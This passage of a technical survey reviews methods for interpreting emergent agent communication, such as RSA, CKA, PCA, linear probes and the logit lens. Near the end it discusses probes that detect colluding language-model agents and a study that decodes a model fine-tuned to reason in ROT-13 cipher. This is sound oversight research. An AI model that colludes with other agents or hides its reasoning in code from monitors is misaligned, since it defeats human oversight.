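In a second game, the two agents saw different pictures of the same two concepts, for example two different beavers. They no longer shared the details of one photograph, which should have encouraged them to communicate about the concepts. Only 19 of the 100 pairs succeeded. These pairs had a sender-receiver score of 0.90, and their scores with the input were 0.40 for the sender and 0.37 for the receiver. Same-concept similarity fell less than before, to 1.07, and the figure for broader classes rose to 0.75. The 81 pairs that failed still had a sender-receiver score of 0.74, so a high score does not even guarantee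 that the agents have a working code.

### Why noise settled the question

An RSA score of 0.33 with the input did not establish that the agents were ignoring concepts. They might have kept a few directions that distinguish concepts and shrunk or stretched the rest, which would lower the score, as it does for the agents with tripled axes. The fall in same-concept similarity made this explanation less likely, but that measure also averages over the whole vector and could miss a small part that the code depends on. More photographs could not have helped much, because objects in photographs vary together with texture, brightness and background.

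Bouchacourt and Baroni gave agents two vectors of random numbers, one of them marked as the target, instead of the input vectors for two pictures. The table gives the average reward, with 50% expected by chance.

| Training game | Same pictures | Different pictures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

If the code had depended on recognising dogs or chairs, success on noise should have fallen towards 50%. It hardly fell for agents trained on the same pictures, so their code does not need concepts. A symbol that works for noise cannot simply mean "beaver", though the agents might still use some conceptual information when it is available. This is more plausible for the second row, where success was 98% on shared pictures and 87% on noise.

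In a further test, Bouchacourt and Baroni showed the sender 1,000 pairs of noise vectors, making each vector the target in turn. In over 99% of pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the target did. This fits a code that describes how the target differs from the other input, for example by having more of some property, rather than one that gives each input a fixed label.

### Topographic similarity and alignment between agents

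Six years later, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* that research on emergent codes had largely overlooked this result. They repeated the experiment with a standard software toolkit and a newer image network, DinoV2, whose weights they kept fixed. Each agent added its own trainable layer on top. The agents learned from 80% of 1,200 photographs in twelve categories, and the rest were held back for testing. The study covered 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length, with 15 random seeds for each.

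In all 42 settings, the agents' similarity structures again moved towards each other and away from the input. The same happened with two other image networks, CLIP and ResNet. Agents trained on photographs again did better than chance on noise. The design favours such drift because the two pictures in a round came from the same category, so naming the category would not have identified the target.

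Kouwenhoven and colleagues also measured topographic similarity, using the input vectors as the meanings. It correlated with the RSA score between the agents at 0.84. They suggest that the listener has to match the speaker's representation using only the messages, which is easier when the messages are structured. If so, topographic similarity partly and indirectly measures how well the agents are aligned, and a change to the game could raise it without making the messages more compositional. The correlation does not show which of the two influences the other, and more successful training could have raised both. A study that reports topographic similarity without inter-agent RSA does not test whether alignment between the agents explains its result.

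Their proposed cure was to penalise drift during training. They added to the usual loss

*L* = (1 − RSA between speaker and listener) + (1 − RSA between speaker and input) + (1 − RSA between listener and input).

All three terms are necessary in principle, because the first alone would reward agents for agreeing with each other even if their representations stopped reflecting the pictures. Ranking is a step function with no useful slope for training, so a smooth approximation replaces it.

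With the penalty, all three scores stayed high as intended, communication succeeded as often as before, and topographic similarity increased. The agents were then tested on Winoground, a set of 400 picture pairs whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as a tree that smashed into a car and a car that smashed into a tree. Messages that combine parts in a meaningful way should help agents tell such pictures apart. But the agents with the penalty did no better than those without it, and they still communicated about noise at above-chance rates.

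A likely reason is that the penalty constrains how the agents represent pictures but not what messages they send. The agents can preserve the whole similarity structure of the input and still send two symbols about some low-level contrast. Also, once training rewards a high RSA score between the agents' representations and the input, that score is no longer evidence about the code, because the penalty alone would produce it.

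### High agreement from almost no messages

*Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi, 2026) applies RSA to a code that arose without a shared reward. Two agents see slightly different crops of the same photograph, each through its own fixed image network. One proposes a sequence of five tokens, and the other either adopts it or keeps its own, depending on which fits its view better. Each agent then trains on the sequences it has settled on.

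For a pair with moderately different image networks, the RSA score between the two agents' message structures reached 0.87. The comparison conditions show how much can be concluded from that score. The last column covers the task in which an agent uses its partner's message to pick the right picture out of ten.

| How the listener treats proposals | RSA between the agents' messages | Correct picture |
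|---|---|---|
| Judges them against its own view | 0.87 | 62% |
| Accepts all of them | 0.77 | 16% |
| Accepts at random, at the same rate as in the first row | 0.01 | 10% |
| Accepts none | 0.04 | 10% |

Agents that accepted every proposal scored nearly as high as agents that judged proposals, but they had only about 3.5 distinct messages between them, compared with 91 in the full system. When both agents give most pictures one of the same few messages, the distances between their messages match almost automatically. Reports of RSA between message structures should therefore include at least a count of distinct messages, and preferably a test of whether the messages identify anything.

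The agents agreed far less with the pictures than with each other, as in the photograph game. The score between one agent's messages and the other's visual structure was only 0.13, compared with 0.05 without communication. The messages still conveyed some visual information, since they let the partner find the right picture 62% of the time. But a few dozen messages cannot reproduce the fine gradations of distance among 5,000 photographs, and RSA counts them all.

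Ochiai and colleagues also used partial correlations to test which agent's visual structure the messages matched more closely. When the agents' image networks were very different, with an RSA score of 0.07 between them, the messages matched one agent's structure somewhat better than the other's. The evidence is thin because each condition had only three training runs.

### Which attribute produces the score

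A single score for how closely the agents' representations match the meaning can hide which part of the meaning they represent. In *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) used 64 kinds of object, which combined four colours, four sizes and four shapes. They built one similarity template for all three attributes together and one for each attribute, in which two objects count as similar only if they share that attribute. They then compared image networks they had trained to emphasise different attributes.

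| Image network | Colour | Size | Shape | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Colour emphasised | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Size emphasised | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Shape emphasised | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| All emphasised | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The first four networks have indistinguishable scores in the last column, although three of them are organised around entirely different attributes. A high score for one attribute limits the scores for the others, because an arrangement that matches the colour template perfectly cannot also match the shape template. A low shape score therefore means that shape contributes little to the overall distances, but the network may still encode shape.

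Ohmer and colleagues used separate templates to track how attributes spread from one agent to another. When an agent with ordinary vision learned the language of a partner that emphasised size or shape, its colour score fell, its score for the partner's attribute rose, and the two agents' similarity structures became more alike. The method depends on having the right templates: in the four-object example, templates for colour and shape alone would miss the agents' second axis, which separates the red circle and the blue square from the other two objects.

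Dominant directions also distort similarity scores when no one has built them in. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares small networks that each compute two features of different difficulty. Easy features accounted for more of the variation in the hidden states, so two networks that computed the same hard features looked less alike than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. *Contravariance Theory* proves that even when two networks compute the same function from the same essential features, raw linear CKA has no guaranteed minimum, since duplicated or redundant features can change it. It proposes removing duplication, redundancy and unequal scaling before comparing. Analysts of emergent codes seldom know beforehand which features are redundant, so in practice this means comparing scores with and without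 rescaling.

Noise can also dominate the similarity score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that when two representations are identical except that one also contains strong noise in many other dimensions, their linear CKA falls to at most the order of √(*k*/*P*), where *k* is the number of signal dimensions and *P* is the number of items. For a two-dimensional signal and 200 items, that is about 0.1.

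### Near neighbours and distant pairs

Most pairs of items are far apart, so global scores depend mostly on those pairs. Wu and Khosla adapt RSA so that the analyst can choose the scale. Their neighbourhood-weighted RSA ranks all pairs as usual, then computes the correlation only over pairs in which one item is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in at least one of the networks. As *k* grows to include every item, the score becomes the ordinary RSA score.

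Two simulations with 20 points in five groups show how far local and global scores can diverge. When the groups change places but keep their internal layout, the local score is 1.00 and the global score is 0.14. When the groups stay in place but the points within each are shuffled, the local score is −0.16 and the global score is 0.93. The second case is the greater concern for an emergent code, because a receiver that has to distinguish a beaver from an otter depends on fine differences that barely affect the global score.

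Across 16 language models reading ordinary web text, Wu and Khosla found that the global score averaged about 0.53, while the score in the smallest neighbourhoods was near 0.10. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested whether networks come to represent the world in a common way as they become more capable. After correcting for chance, agreement on which items are neighbours still rose with capability, but most of the rise in global similarity disappeared. This result is compatible with Wu and Khosla's, although it seems to be the reverse. Wu and Khosla compare scales within a given pair of models, whereas Gröger and colleagues look at trends across models. Gröger and colleagues also found that networks agreed on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them, and the local version of RSA ranks those distances.

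Similarity measures that emphasise near neighbours need more data than global ones. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between image networks was stable with 10,000 pictures, while a local version needed 30,000 and depended more on which pictures were sampled.

### The choice of items

An RSA score depends on the items used to compute it. If the test set does not pair every colour with every shape, the score is misleading, just as a probe's results would be. When the analyst cannot get every combination of attributes, as with much natural text and many photographs, they can often change one property and measure the effect.

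Wu and Khosla's counterfactual RSA does this for pairs of networks. It leaves the first network's similarity structure as it is. For the second, it compares each original item with altered versions of the other items:

ρ(*d*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ), *d*(*b*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ′)),

where *d* is a distance and *b*ⱼ′ is the second network's state for the altered version of item *j*. If the score falls, the agreement between the networks depended on the property that changed. For language models, adding or removing a negation lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom ("the doctor advised the president") hardly changed it, so on those sentences the models' agreement rested largely on the words they contained. Applied to a code, the same test could compare the sender's states with the receiver's after someone has altered a single symbol in each message.

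Their controls also indicate how high scores can be without a code. Models that had never exchanged a message scored 0.31 with each other on lists of made-up words. Two language-model agents that invent a shorthand would start from a similar level of agreement, so only a rise above that level could be attributed to the code.

### Scores expected by chance

The example with four objects showed that linear CKA can be high for unrelated representations, and the problem gets worse with more dimensions. For two sets of independent random numbers, each with *N* items in *d* dimensions, linear CKA is about *d*/(*N* + *d*). With 200 items and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.95. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) therefore recommends a debiased version, especially for comparing spaces of very different sizes. However, *Estimating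 Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular corrected version can give arbitrarily low scores for perfectly aligned representations if the analyst has recorded only some of the units, and offers a replacement.

Gröger and colleagues use a correction that works for any measure. Keep the first network's items in order, shuffle the second's, and recompute the score, say 200 times. Let τ be the value that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

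max((*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0),

where *s* is the original score and 1 the highest possible. A result no better than chance becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1.

Picking the best layers inflates these scores, as it does a probe's, and two 30-layer agents have 900 pairs of layers to choose from. This can be corrected by applying each shuffle to all layers at once, taking the best score again, and calibrating the original best score against those maxima. In a study of 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before these corrections and 0.45 after them. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours.

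Shuffling assumes that the items are interchangeable. When they come in groups, such as ten photographs of the same beaver, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping. A score can also pass such a test and still be small. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026) compared a model's states with the directions of movement they represented and found RSA scores of 0.035 to 0.074, compared with 0.029 for an untrained encoder. With 124,750 pairs, even such small values are statistically significant, and the paper warns against reading them as large effects.

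### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers have tested similarity measures by checking whether networks that score as similar also behave similarly. The ReSi benchmark does this with 14 network designs trained on seven datasets of images, text and graphs, with ten random seeds each. For every pair of seeds, it compares the networks' similarity score with the difference in their accuracy or outputs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which compares its own method with 24 others on ReSi, notes that the performance of such measures depends heavily on the task. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) finds that different measures often give conflicting pictures, and recommends combining several.

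Part of the conflict has a mathematical cause. If a network multiplies its hidden states by an invertible matrix and the next layer multiplies by the inverse, the network's outputs stay the same, but the distances between its hidden states can change almost arbitrarily. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this for networks with only linear layers. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably along a random walk through solutions that compute the same function, unless a constraint forced every solution to have the same similarity structure. Davari et al. (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed how easily this happens in practice by altering networks' representations so that CKA changed substantially but the networks' behaviour did not.

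For an emergent code, this makes a low score between sender and receiver hard to interpret, because the receiver may have all the sender's information in a different layout. A high score on many well-chosen items is more informative, since unrelated networks rarely arrange hundreds of objects the same way by accident. But a high score does not identify the axes of the shared arrangement. The agents in the photograph game scored 0.98, and nobody has managed to describe the arrangement they share.

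## Finding the directions in hidden states that carry a meaning

An analyst can look for the directions that carry colour or shape in two ways. The first is to find the directions along which the hidden states vary most, which requires no hypothesis. The second is to choose a variable in advance and train a probe to predict it from the states. It helps to use both, because the directions of greatest variation may have nothing to do with the message, and a probe finds only variables that someone has thought of.

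### Principal components and effective dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of states varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The analyst subtracts the average state from each state and computes the covariance matrix, which records how every pair of entries varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. If the eigenvalues are 6, 3 and 1, the first direction accounts for 60% of the variance and the first two for 90%.

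The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

For eigenvalues of 6, 3 and 1, the participation ratio is 100/46, or about 2.17. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a single nonzero one would give 1. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) explains that the ratio is close to *D* when *D* directions have similar variance and the rest have very little. Weak directions have little effect on the ratio, so adding a fourth eigenvalue of 0.1 would raise it only to 2.22.

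Small samples make the ratio too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule. If the analyst records every entry of *P* states, then

1/measured ≈ 1/*P* + 1/true.

If the true dimension is 100, the estimate is about 33 with 50 states and about 67 with 200. Two codes can therefore seem to differ in dimension only because one sample contains more messages. The bias comes from terms that count the same state twice, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues propose a corrected estimate that leaves those terms out.

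Noise makes the participation ratio too high. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that noise of equal strength in all directions adds the same amount to every eigenvalue. If the states above have 100 entries, 97 of their 100 eigenvalues are zero without noise. Adding 0.1 to every eigenvalue raises the participation ratio from 2.2 to 8.2, although the code is the same. The paper corrects for this by averaging each item's states separately over two halves of the data and using the covariance between the halves, in which independent noise tends to cancel.

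Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a state within the set of states, even if that set is curved. Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single angle locates each of them. A common estimator, TwoNN, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly in *d* dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the points, which is half on a line and a quarter on a plane. Chun, Canatar and colleagues note that such estimates do not depend on sample size but are often very sensitive to noise. They also fail for a code with few distinct messages, because many states are identical to their nearest neighbours.

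### What a low dimension implies

When the participation ratio is low, a plot of a few principal components will show most of the variation. The ratio does not measure how much information the code carries. Eight well-separated points on one line have a ratio of 1 and can carry three bits. Nine equally common messages that each consist of a single 1 and eight 0s have a ratio of 8 but carry only about 3.2 bits.

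The largest components may not be the ones the receiver uses, either. In the example with eigenvalues of 6, 3 and 1, the receiver could depend entirely on the third direction, which a two-dimensional plot leaves out.

Even when PCA finds the right subspace, its axes may not match any variable. The agents in the four-object example represent the red circle as (1, 1), the red square as (−1, −1), the blue circle as (1, −1) and the blue square as (−1, 1). The two eigenvalues are equal, so PCA could return any pair of perpendicular axes. Finding out what the directions mean requires labels.

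### Training a linear probe

A linear probe computes a score for each possible value of a variable from the hidden state *h*:

scores = *Wh* + *b*.

A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. To train the probe, the analyst labels each recorded state with the variable's true value and adjusts *W* and *b* until the correct labels get high probabilities. The analyst keeps some inputs out of training, and accuracy on those inputs shows how well the probe can read the variable. For a variable with two values, a single score, *w* · *h* + *b*, is enough, and its sign gives the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also describes a method without training, which subtracts the average state of one class from that of the other and uses the difference as the direction.

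Both methods find shape in the agents' four vectors. The circles average (1, 0) and the squares (−1, 0), so the first entry gives the shape. Neither method finds colour, because the red objects and the blue objects both average (0, 0). To get all the colours right, a probe would need to give positive scores to the red objects, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative scores to the blue ones. Adding the two red scores cancels *w* and leaves 2*b*, so *b* would have to be positive. The two blue scores also add up to 2*b*, so *b* would have to be negative too, which is impossible.

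The product of the state's two entries determines colour completely, but a linear probe can get colour right for at most three of the four objects. For example, predicting "red" only when the two entries add up to more than 1 gets everything right except the red square. Standard training would not find even this rule, because with equal numbers of all four objects it ends with weights of zero, and the probe only guesses.

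A small neural network used as a probe could learn that product, but its success would be harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that a flexible probe may itself compute the variable from unrelated features or exploit noise in a small dataset. They advise using the simplest probe that works.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Grammar does not predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on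 the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% is the weakest evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

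For an emergent code, the analyst can give each distinct object a random label, keep each label as frequent as in the real task, and train the same kind of probe. This works only with many distinct objects. There are three ways to divide the four objects into two pairs. A linear probe on the agents' vectors can read two of these divisions perfectly and the third, colour, with 75% accuracy. Random labels would therefore score 92% on average, and selectivity for shape would be only 8 points, even though the probe can read shape perfectly.

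Later work questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels make the task unlike real language, where a word's part of speech can depend on context. A lookup table with no trained parameters would solve the random-label task for every word seen in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a randomly initialised network instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the states as well as on the probe. Low selectivity may mean only that the states identify each object clearly, as a good code should. Reporting the accuracies on real and random labels, along with the probe's accuracy on an untrained network, is more informative than reporting only the difference between the first two.

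### Circles

A variable that wraps around, such as the month, may lie on a circle. Suppose January is at 0° and each later month is 30° further round. A straight line can separate any one month from the others, so a probe with twelve possible answers would score 100%, but we couldn't infer the circle from that score. No single direction puts the months in order. Along the horizontal axis, for example, February and December coincide.

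To look for a circle in an unknown code, the analyst can average the hidden states for each value of a variable, plot the averages on two principal components, and fit one rotation that takes each average to the next. If the code represents the variable as cyclic, the same rotation should take the last value back to the first, even if the analyst left that pair out of the fit. Without this check, the analyst could easily mistake an arch for a circle, because ordered variables that do not wrap around, such as distance, often form an arch in such plots.

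### Roles and fillers

A message about several objects has to convey which property belongs to which object. If a state were the sum of one vector per concept, "red circle, blue square" and "blue circle, red square" would produce the same state. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, test whether networks avoid this by using tensor product representations. In this scheme, each piece of content (a filler, such as "red") and each position it can occupy (a role, such as "colour of the circle") has its own vector. Multiplying every entry of a filler's vector by every entry of its role's vector gives a grid of numbers, and the state is the sum of these grids.

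Let red be (1, 2) and blue be (3, 0), and let the circle's role be (1, 1) and the square's role be (1, −1). "Red circle, blue square" then becomes a grid with rows (4, −2) and (2, 2). Multiplying the grid by (½, ½) gives (1, 2), so the circle is red, and multiplying it by (½, −½) gives (3, 0), so the square is blue. Swapping the colours gives a different grid, with rows (4, 2) and (2, −2). A linear operation can read each colour, so ordinary linear probes succeed on such states without revealing the scheme.

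To test for the scheme itself, Zhang and McCoy trained a model to construct a network's states from fillers and roles alone. For small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, the constructed states explained 94% of the variance. When the constructed states replaced the real ones, the networks' decoders still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the constructed states explained over 90% of the variance in models built to represent sentences and over 60% in general language models.

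To interpret an unknown code, an analyst would have to guess the roles and fillers, fit their vectors on some combinations, and test the fit by sending the receiver messages constructed for the remaining combinations. It is quicker to check whether changing one filler always shifts the state by the same vector. The agents' four vectors fail this check, because changing a square to a circle adds (2, 2) for red objects and (2, −2) for blue ones. So no single vector turns every square into a circle, although shape can still be read linearly from the state.

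### Operations as linear maps

A linear map can describe changes that a fixed step cannot. In the same example, reversing the sign of the second entry turns every red object into the blue object of the same shape, and vice versa. An analyst looking for a colour direction would find none, but could recover this rule exactly by fitting one matrix to all four changes of colour.

Andreas and Klein used this method in 2017 to find negation in the 64-number messages of their speaker network. Their map *N* is the matrix that minimises

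Σ |*Nf* − *f*′|²,

where *f* and *f*′ are messages whose descriptions negate each other. For "and" and "or", they added the two messages before applying the matrix, so that the order would not matter. A 64-by-64 matrix has 4,096 adjustable entries and can fit a small set of pairs by accident, so the evidence for the maps is how well they worked on new messages.

They also compared the listener's choices with a simpler rule, that the listener accepts only exact copies of the objects a message first referred to. For "and", this rule matched the listener on 81% of individual objects, so the logical prediction's 90% is a modest improvement. The difference is much clearer for agreement on every object in every scene, where the logical prediction scored 37% and the simple rule 1%.

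To apply the method to an unknown code, the analyst first needs pairs of messages that differ by the same operation. The analyst can find such pairs by recording how the receiver interprets each message in many scenes, as Andreas and Klein did. This requires no assumptions about how the vectors are arranged.

Hidden states may represent relations between objects by distance as well as direction. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of structures such as spatial layouts, family trees and metro maps. They trained a linear map from the hidden states to a space where the distance between two items reflects how closely they are related and the direction reflects the type of relation. In the middle layers of a Llama 3 model, the rank correlation with the true structure reached about 0.8 for distance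 and 0.5 to 0.7 for direction, compared with about 0 in an untrained version. Related items tend to appear close together in a text, so they added a list of all the items in a fixed order at the end and recorded the states there. The probe needs a separate state for each item, so it could work on agents' shorthand but not directly on a code that compresses a whole scene into one vector.

### What probes have found in trained agents

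*Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (Patel, Wani and colleagues, 2021) studied two agents searching simulated homes for coloured objects. The navigator sees through a camera and knows which colour to find. The oracle has a map that shows the objects and the navigator. They exchange messages twice at every step, and each message is two numbers. When the agents had to find a series of three objects, they found 63% of them with these messages, 28% with random messages and 26% with none.

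A linear probe predicted from the navigator's first message which of eight colours it was looking for 69.7% of the time, and was more accurate when the object was farther behind the navigator. Another probe used the oracle's second message to predict the angle between the navigator's heading and the object. It picked the correct one of four 45° ranges 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and was more accurate when the object was close and in front. The oracle's second message hardly distinguished left from right, but its first message did, and a probe on that first message picked the correct one of eight ranges 51% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

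The navigator turns towards its goal, so the goal may be in front of it more often than behind, in which case these chance levels are too low. Patel and colleagues also checked the messages for other variables, such as the best next action, and found no strong signal, which supports the reading. Although the messages were readable, they were not always useful. Once the object was in view, replacing the oracle's messages with random ones did not affect the navigator's performance.

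The direction of prediction also matters, because a symbol can be completely predictable from the situation and still convey very little about it. In a version with a two-word vocabulary, Patel and colleagues sorted the messages into three symbols and trained a classifier to predict the symbol from the situation. Given the object's colour, it predicted the navigator's symbol almost perfectly. But the navigator sent one symbol for red, white and black and another for the other five colours. If all eight colours were equally common, someone who saw only the symbol could name the right colour at most 25% of the time.

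Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, trained agents to choose their messages from a small set of learned vectors, called prototypes. In a pursuit task, one agent had to guide another to its location on a 9-by-9 grid. The agents used nine prototypes, each for a different patch of the grid. Prototypes that lay close together referred to nearby patches, and the distance between two prototypes explained about half of the variance in the distance between their locations. The agents could also communicate locations with messages made of a single 1 and otherwise 0s, but any two such messages are the same distance apart, so those distances contain no information about the grid.

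The researchers then tested whether people could use this arrangement. Participants worked with an agent and saw the messages positioned by the first two principal components. A comparison group saw the same layout, but with messages assigned to positions at random. The layout helped when participants chose the messages. The search then took 13.1 steps on average with prototypes and 14.5 in the comparison group. When participants had to interpret the messages, the difference was not significant.

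In a traffic task, cars that could not see each other used prototypes to avoid collisions at a junction. Karten and colleagues found that a car sent the same prototype whether it was about to move or brake. The prototypes often corresponded to a lane instead of an exact location, and one of them conveyed no information. The cars sent most of their information when they entered and less later, which suggests that the others remembered it.

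Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, trained two agents to meet at a treasure on a 5-by-5 grid, using four symbols. A classifier predicted an agent's situation from these symbols with 58% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance and 100% for a protocol that Zhang designed. That protocol assigns one symbol to each quadrant in which the treasure can lie relative to the agent. Its perfect score suggests that the classifier had to predict those same quadrants, in which case the designed protocol was certain to score 100%. The 58% would then measure how closely the learned code matches Zhang's categories, and the code could convey something else precisely.

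The code could also be largely unnecessary. Each agent sees the treasure and its own position, so it could walk to the treasure and wait without receiving any message, and the experiment had no condition without messages. Zhang also reports that the entropy of the symbols reached 2.6 bits, but a symbol chosen from a set of four can carry at most 2 bits, so the paper's claim that the code grew more complex needs checking.

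### Reading the wrong variable

Without crossed inputs, a probe can detect a variable that is only correlated with the intended one. In the traffic task, for example, a car's location depends partly on how long it has been driving, so a probe for location might detect time instead unless the data include cars that reach the same place at different times.

The same problem affects probes meant to detect language-model agents that coordinate to steer a group's decision. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026), Mohsin and Rahman added agents that were told to coordinate but declined. They measured how often a probe gave a coordinating agent a higher score than one that had declined, where 0.5 is chance. Their best probe's rate fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the agents' context, so it had mostly detected the instruction rather than the decision. A second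 probe, trained on agents that had all received the same instruction and chosen freely whether to follow it, still reached 0.73 without the instruction, so the hidden states do contain some information about the decision.

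## Reading a code through the model's own vocabulary

When the agents are language models, an analyst can start without the labels that a probe needs, because the output layer that a model uses to choose its next token already links directions in the hidden states to words. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies this layer to hidden states from earlier in the network.

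### Comparing a hidden state with every word

The output layer stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. With these vectors as the rows of a matrix *W*, the logit lens is

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*h*)),

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies to its final state. The score of each token is the dot product of its vector with the rescaled state, so a token scores highly if the state points in its direction. The analyst reads off the tokens with the highest scores.

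Suppose the state is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three words. Without the rescaling, the lens gives:

| Word | Output direction | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 2 | 72% |
| circle | (0, 1) | 1 | 27% |
| blue | (−1, 0) | −2 | 1% |

A word's score depends on the length of its vector as well as its direction. If the vector for "circle" were (0, 3), "circle" would score 3 and rank above "red", even though the state would still point more towards "red".

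*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the method assumes a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction the concept will have at the output. This is plausible for later layers, since each layer adds to the same running vector, but less so for early ones. The method also needs a vocabulary that people understand. In small agents trained from scratch, the output layer contains only the code's symbols, so the method would translate one unknown symbol into another.

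### A model that reasons in cipher

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested the logit lens on a model whose written reasoning was unreadable but had a known translation. They collected responses to ordinary user prompts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They left the answers in English but converted the reasoning to ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". Fine-tuning on 85,500 of these examples taught the model to reason in the cipher. The fine-tuning left the output layer unchanged, so the word directions that the lens relies on stayed the same.

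The test had 50 multi-step questions. One asked for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, so the model had to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. In its enciphered reasoning, it named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time, allowing for small misspellings.

Fang and Marks measured how likely the lens was to return the English translation of each word of the reasoning. This probability was low at layer 40 and highest around layer 58 of 80. In later layers, the model has to turn the content into enciphered fragments.

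They also looked for the people and states without using the output layer. They recorded the model's hidden state after it read a name such as "Sally Ride" in plain English, subtracted the hidden states for random words, and compared the result with the hidden states during enciphered reasoning. The similarity rose where the reasoning mentioned that person, most strongly around layer 20. The model therefore represented the concept in a recognisable form many layers before the lens could read it well. An analyst who used only the lens, and only on early layers, could have concluded that the meaning was absent.

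To reconstruct whole transcripts, Fang and Marks took the top token at each position and dropped repeats. A small language model then rewrote the string as a readable paragraph, and a larger one graded from 0 to 10 how similar it was to the deciphered reasoning. Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over neighbouring layers hardly helped, but discarding tokens with low scores improved the result significantly. As a baseline, the grader also compared transcripts of two randomly chosen questions. This baseline is fairly demanding because all 50 questions follow the same template and their transcripts share much of their wording.

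The rewriting step can add claims that were not in the reasoning. For a question about the US secretary of state in 2009, the enciphered reasoning named Hillary Clinton. The lens transcript contained her name but also the fragment "Cond" several times. The small model turned this into Condoleezza Rice and added that she had served under George W. Bush. The fragment might be noise, or the reasoning model might have considered Rice, who held the post until January 2009. In the Sally Ride example, the rewritten version added her birth year, 1951, which was not in the reasoning. An analyst should keep the raw tokens and check every detail of the rewritten paragraph against them.

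Researchers chose ROT-13, taught it to the model, and could decode it exactly. It is useful for calibrating the method because they could check every reading against the true text. But every enciphered word has an English counterpart, which may not be true of a code that agents develop themselves. Fang and Marks add that training on translations of the model's own English reasoning may have favoured a solution that kept English in the middle layers. A code that arises through reinforcement learning may be less closely tied to English.

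### Familiar words behind unfamiliar forms

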